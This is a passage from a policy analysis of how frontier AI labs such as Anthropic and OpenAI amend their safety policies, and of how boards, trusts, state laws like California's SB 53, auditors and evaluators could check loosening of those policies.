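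Anthropic's eventual determination was cautious, but it first appeared in an amendment to the company's stock market filing. Anthropic did not say there which future models it meant or how much faster it expected research to become, and Zinner found no separate announcement. If a lab used private forecasts to decide that it had not met a threshold, outsiders would have just as little to examine. A veto over changes to the policy's text would not help unless the reviewing body could also see the forecasts and dispute the conclusion.

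A lab can also let its policy go out of date. When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI's framework still had no specific safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain also noted that the framework predates OpenAI's restructuring, so it does not mention that the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release.

Nobody proposed an amendment, so a reviewing body would have had nothing to refuse. A policy could prevent this by barring the use of any model at a level for which the policy has no safeguards. Management would then have to submit a new text to the reviewing body before proceeding. An expiry date for the whole policy would be riskier, since the lab might let the policy lapse.

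### A second, narrower document

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to legal duties such as reporting on models and responding to incidents.

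Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law for breaking the new framework, but the framework leaves out several of the company's older promises.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No such commitment |
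| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for assessing dangers, thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The coalition somewhat overstated the change when it counted this as OpenAI walking back its commitments. OpenAI did not delete anything from the older framework, and in August it paused work on Astra partly because of that framework. But the new document changes OpenAI's incentives. OpenAI has a legal reason to keep the promises in the new document, but mainly a reputational reason to keep the stronger ones in the older framework. If it is short of time or money, it can neglect the stronger promises without ever amending them.

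Anthropic adopted a separate compliance framework before OpenAI did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind and that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. Anthropic says it separated the two because laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and it wants its main policy to focus on the measures it considers most important.

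A good argument for having a separate legal document is that it lets a lab promise more elsewhere. If a lab could be fined for missing any goal it published, its lawyers would advise it to publish fewer and vaguer goals. The arrangement becomes harder to defend if the lab gradually treats the legal document as its real policy.

A reviewing body whose veto named only the Preparedness Framework could not have blocked the Frontier Governance Framework, even if it thought the new document too weak. To close this gap, the veto would have to apply to any document in which the lab says how it manages catastrophic risk, including those it writes for regulators. Before the lab adopts a legal document, the reviewing body could ask management to list each promise in the main policy that the document leaves out and explain why. It would not need to approve every legal filing in detail.

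## Who can enforce the arrangement

Suppose a lab needs an independent trust's consent to loosen its safety policy. The trustees refuse, and the company's board publishes a looser policy anyway. The trustees can protest or resign, as most of Axon's ethics board did, but they may also want a court to restore the old policy. Whether a court would do so depends largely on which document contains the consent rule.

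### Why the document matters

| Where the consent rule appears | Who can remove the rule | Who could go to court over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | The board | Probably nobody, unless a statute gives the policy legal force |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and often the board | Stockholders |
| Charter | Board and stockholders together, plus anyone else whose consent the charter requires | Stockholders, including the holder of a special share |
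| Contract | The parties | The parties and anyone the contract allows to enforce it |
| Agreement with a state official | The lab and the official | The official |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names, often an attorney general |

The rule is weakest if it is written in the safety policy, because the policy is a company's account of how it intends to act, and its readers generally have no contract with the company. If Anthropic's board amended its policy without consulting the trustees, the trustees would have no obvious way to sue and would have to rely on removing the directors they elect.

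The charter is stronger because it limits the directors' own power. A court can set aside a decision that the charter did not allow them to make, and they normally cannot amend the charter by themselves. Bylaws also bind the directors, but many companies let the directors amend them. Directors at those companies could delete a consent rule from the bylaws and loosen the safety policy the same day.

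A lab would not want its whole safety policy in its charter, because correcting a definition might then require a stockholder vote. One sentence in the charter would be enough to keep any loosening of the policy from taking effect without the written consent of whoever holds the trust's special share. The charter would also have to define a loosening or name someone to decide what counts as one.

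A contract can have a similar effect. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions without the approval of a particular person or body. But a contract helps only if someone entitled to enforce it is willing to sue. OpenAI's Foundation and company have an unpublished contract on the Safety and Security Committee's right of approval. If the company ignored that right, the Foundation's board would presumably have to decide whether to sue, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. California's attorney general might step in, because OpenAI promised the state that the contract would exist.

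Even if someone is willing to sue, the court may not act before the change takes effect. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, whose powers came from a contract with Unilever, sued in 2022 to stop a deal over the company's Israeli business. A federal judge refused to block the deal while the case went on, and the two sides settled that December. A lab that wanted its board's veto to work could agree in advance to keep the old policy in force until a court rules and to pay the board's legal costs. There is little case law, since Fortune counted only three companies that had ever given bodies like these power over investors.

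### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so a bad policy change might violate their directors' duty to weigh the public interest. *Public Benefit Corporations*, a subchapter of Delaware's corporation law, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. But this requirement gives directors no duty to the people affected. A family that lost someone to a weapon built with a model's help could not sue the directors for balancing these interests badly.

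Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can bring that claim. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% would have been $30 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, the threshold is $2 million, which a charity or a wealthy critic could afford. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its stockholders still need 2%, which was worth $10 billion at the roughly $500 billion value implied by the Foundation's stake in 2025.

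Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. Under the law, directors meet their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation.

Suppose Anthropic's directors spend an afternoon considering management's argument that competitors have made a threshold pointless, and then vote to raise the threshold. A plaintiff would have to show that no sensible director could have agreed with management. That would be nearly impossible, because GovAI's researchers, who were independent of Anthropic, largely accepted a similar argument in February 2026.

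A consent rule in the charter would support a much simpler claim, because the court would only have to decide whether the required person had consented, not judge how the directors weighed safety against money. The 2% requirement applies to suits over the balancing duty. Its wording doesn't cover claims that the board broke a specific charter term, so the holder of a single special share could presumably sue.

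Public benefit corporations must also report to their stockholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their public benefit. A charter or bylaw can require them to publish the report or obtain periodic certification from a third party. A lab could use such a provision to have a third party certify that it had followed its amendment clause, but the certification would come after the change.

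### Who may enforce the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected their job. Delaware law therefore provides for "enforcers." Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the trust's terms can name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, appoints one if nobody is serving. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint an enforcer, but "a general public interest" is not enough. The trust's terms can also give certain people the exclusive right to enforce it.

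According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These parties are poorly placed to correct trustees who are too lenient. Suppose the trustees had a veto but approved every loosening of the safety policy to stay on good terms with management. The company would have no reason to sue them, and most large stockholders would gain from the looser policy. Both would have strong reason to sue trustees who blocked too many changes.

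Anthropic could correct this by also naming an outside enforcer, such as a university or a safety research organization. By default, the law would treat the enforcer as a fiduciary, so it would have to serve the trust's purpose rather than its own interests. One legal route for modifying a purpose trust would then also require the enforcer's agreement.

The trustees are in a better position when the company is at fault. They can presumably sue over the rights attached to their share and over their information agreement with the company, because they hold the share and signed the agreement. Neither the share nor the agreement backs the company's duty to consult them on the safety policy. The trustees also have to consider that the founders and employees could end their powers, since thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the two groups can together overrule them.

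### What the law requires when a policy changes

Three American states and the European Union have rules on how large developers change their safety frameworks. None requires an independent body, or even the company's own board, to approve a change.

| Rules | What a lab must do when its framework changes | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
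| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Republish the text with a justification after a material change | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Attorney general; annual outside audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Record how and why the text changed, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted version within five business days | European Commission, under the EU's AI Act |

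California's law applies its framework rules to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must review their frameworks every year and describe how they update them, including any criteria that trigger an update. A lab can meet the description requirement by writing that its chief executive may change the framework at any time.

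New York's law is similar, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the penalties, which the state cut from $10 million and $30 million. New York has also given a new state office the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could perhaps ask for more detail on how labs approve changes, but a rule requiring an outsider's consent would go well beyond what the legislature chose.

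Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same duty in Illinois to publish and justify changes. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois or New York laws, and Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's law.

The EU code is voluntary, but labs can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Besides its rules on updates, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the text quoted by METR. A lab therefore cannot loosen its policy by deleting the only remaining tier that its model has not reached, though it can still choose where that tier begins.

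The American penalties are tiny for the largest labs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. A lab may still want to avoid a small penalty, since a state attorney general's lawsuit would embarrass it in front of customers and other regulators.

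### How a disclosure law could back a veto

California's law may nonetheless let a lab give a board's veto legal force. A large developer must comply with its published framework, which must cover how the framework is updated. If the framework requires an independent board's written consent for any loosening, and management loosens it without that consent, the lab has apparently violated it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

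Employees who assess catastrophic risk could report the breach to the attorney general, and the law forbids the lab to retaliate against them. Their reports would be valuable because staff may be the only people outside management who know the vote never happened. But the statute itself provides only for a penalty, not for restoring the old text of the safety policy. The rule requiring the board's consent would also have to cover its own repeal.

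OpenAI and Anthropic keep the documents for their legal duties separate from their main safety policies, so a veto in the main policy might fall outside the duty to comply. An attorney general could argue that the law defines a framework by its content, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the main policy counts whatever the lab calls it. No court appears to have decided this question.

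The law's broader ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a lab announced that its trustees had approved a change when they had refused, it could face a penalty even if the policy had no legal force. The ban would not help if the lab openly admitted overruling them.

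A lab that voluntarily puts a veto in its legal framework risks a penalty that its competitors avoid by promising less. Legislators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to name an independent body that must consent before the developer loosens its safety policy, but so far they have not.

### Auditors, evaluators and the White House accord

Illinois comes closest to checking whether labs follow procedure. From January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to test their compliance with the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that California and New York require no such audits. If a framework required the board's consent to changes, an auditor could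 probably check whether the lab had obtained it, but would have no authority to reject a change that had followed the procedure.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, also relies on audits. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding."

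According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord.

None of these commitments covers amendments to a safety policy. The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If management decides that a filter should block less, an auditor may find that the weaker filter is working as intended. The minimum standards could limit this if they are demanding and the companies cannot easily rewrite them. The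 board committees could also choose to examine policy changes, but the accord does not give them a veto.

Evaluators who work inside a lab might notice a change earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. As thezvi reads Anthropic's listing documents, the company commits to embedded evaluators unilaterally, but its other proposals for pacing AI development would have to apply across the industry. The four organizations embedded at OpenAI also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

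An embedded evaluator who learned that a lab planned to raise a threshold could warn the lab's board or trustees while they could still object. But neither lab is known to have given its evaluators a formal role in amending its safety policy, and an evaluator who depends on the lab for access may hesitate to oppose management over a draft.

A procedural review would suit an amendment clause better. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside party to check about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments. Such a reviewer could read the board's minutes and ask the trustees what papers they had received and when. The trustees' answers would be more informative than the minutes, because Anthropic's duty to consult is easy to meet on paper. But an annual review might not reveal a missed consultation until ten months after the new policy took effect.

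### Whether disclosure and audits are enough

Supporters of disclosure can point out that it leaves decisions with people who understand the models, while making them explain themselves. California's legislature found that greater transparency can advance accountability. If a lab has to publish its reason for a change and cannot lawfully lie about it, journalists, customers and rival researchers can test that reason. If the reason is bad, legislators can respond, and voters can remove legislators but not trustees. Anthropic's correction of the ambiguities that readers found in version 3.0 is some evidence that scrutiny works.

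Audits address the objection that a lab may not follow its published policies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work. National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while an independent assessor can keep management from being the only judge of its own controls. On this view, a compulsory veto would add delay and unaccountable power to a system that could already expose most misconduct.

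An audit compares a lab's conduct with the lab's own rules, so loosening the rules makes the audit easier to pass. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and a new model scores 55. On March 1 the lab raises the limit to 60. On March 2 it releases the model without the safeguards, and on March 31 it publishes its justification for the change. The lab has met California's deadline for publishing the justification, and if its framework allowed management to make the change, an auditor might have no breach to report. The transparency report that California requires at release might reveal the new limit, but nobody could use it to stop the release.

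Disclosure also doesn't help much when a lab is willing to defend what it has done. Anthropic published and explained its February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, and critics attacked it in detail. Whether or not Anthropic was right, its critics could only try to persuade it, and it did not restore the promise they most wanted back.

Disclosure with audits therefore seems adequate for changes that a lab can reverse before anyone is hurt, which are probably most changes. It is weakest when a lab loosens its policy and immediately releases a model it cannot recall. Regulators could reduce that weakness without creating a veto by requiring labs to publish any loosening 30 days before it takes effect and asking auditors to report which of the year's releases would have broken the policy in force when the year began. In the example, the lab would have to hold the model until March 31 or add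 the safeguards, and the audit would list the release even though it broke no current rule.
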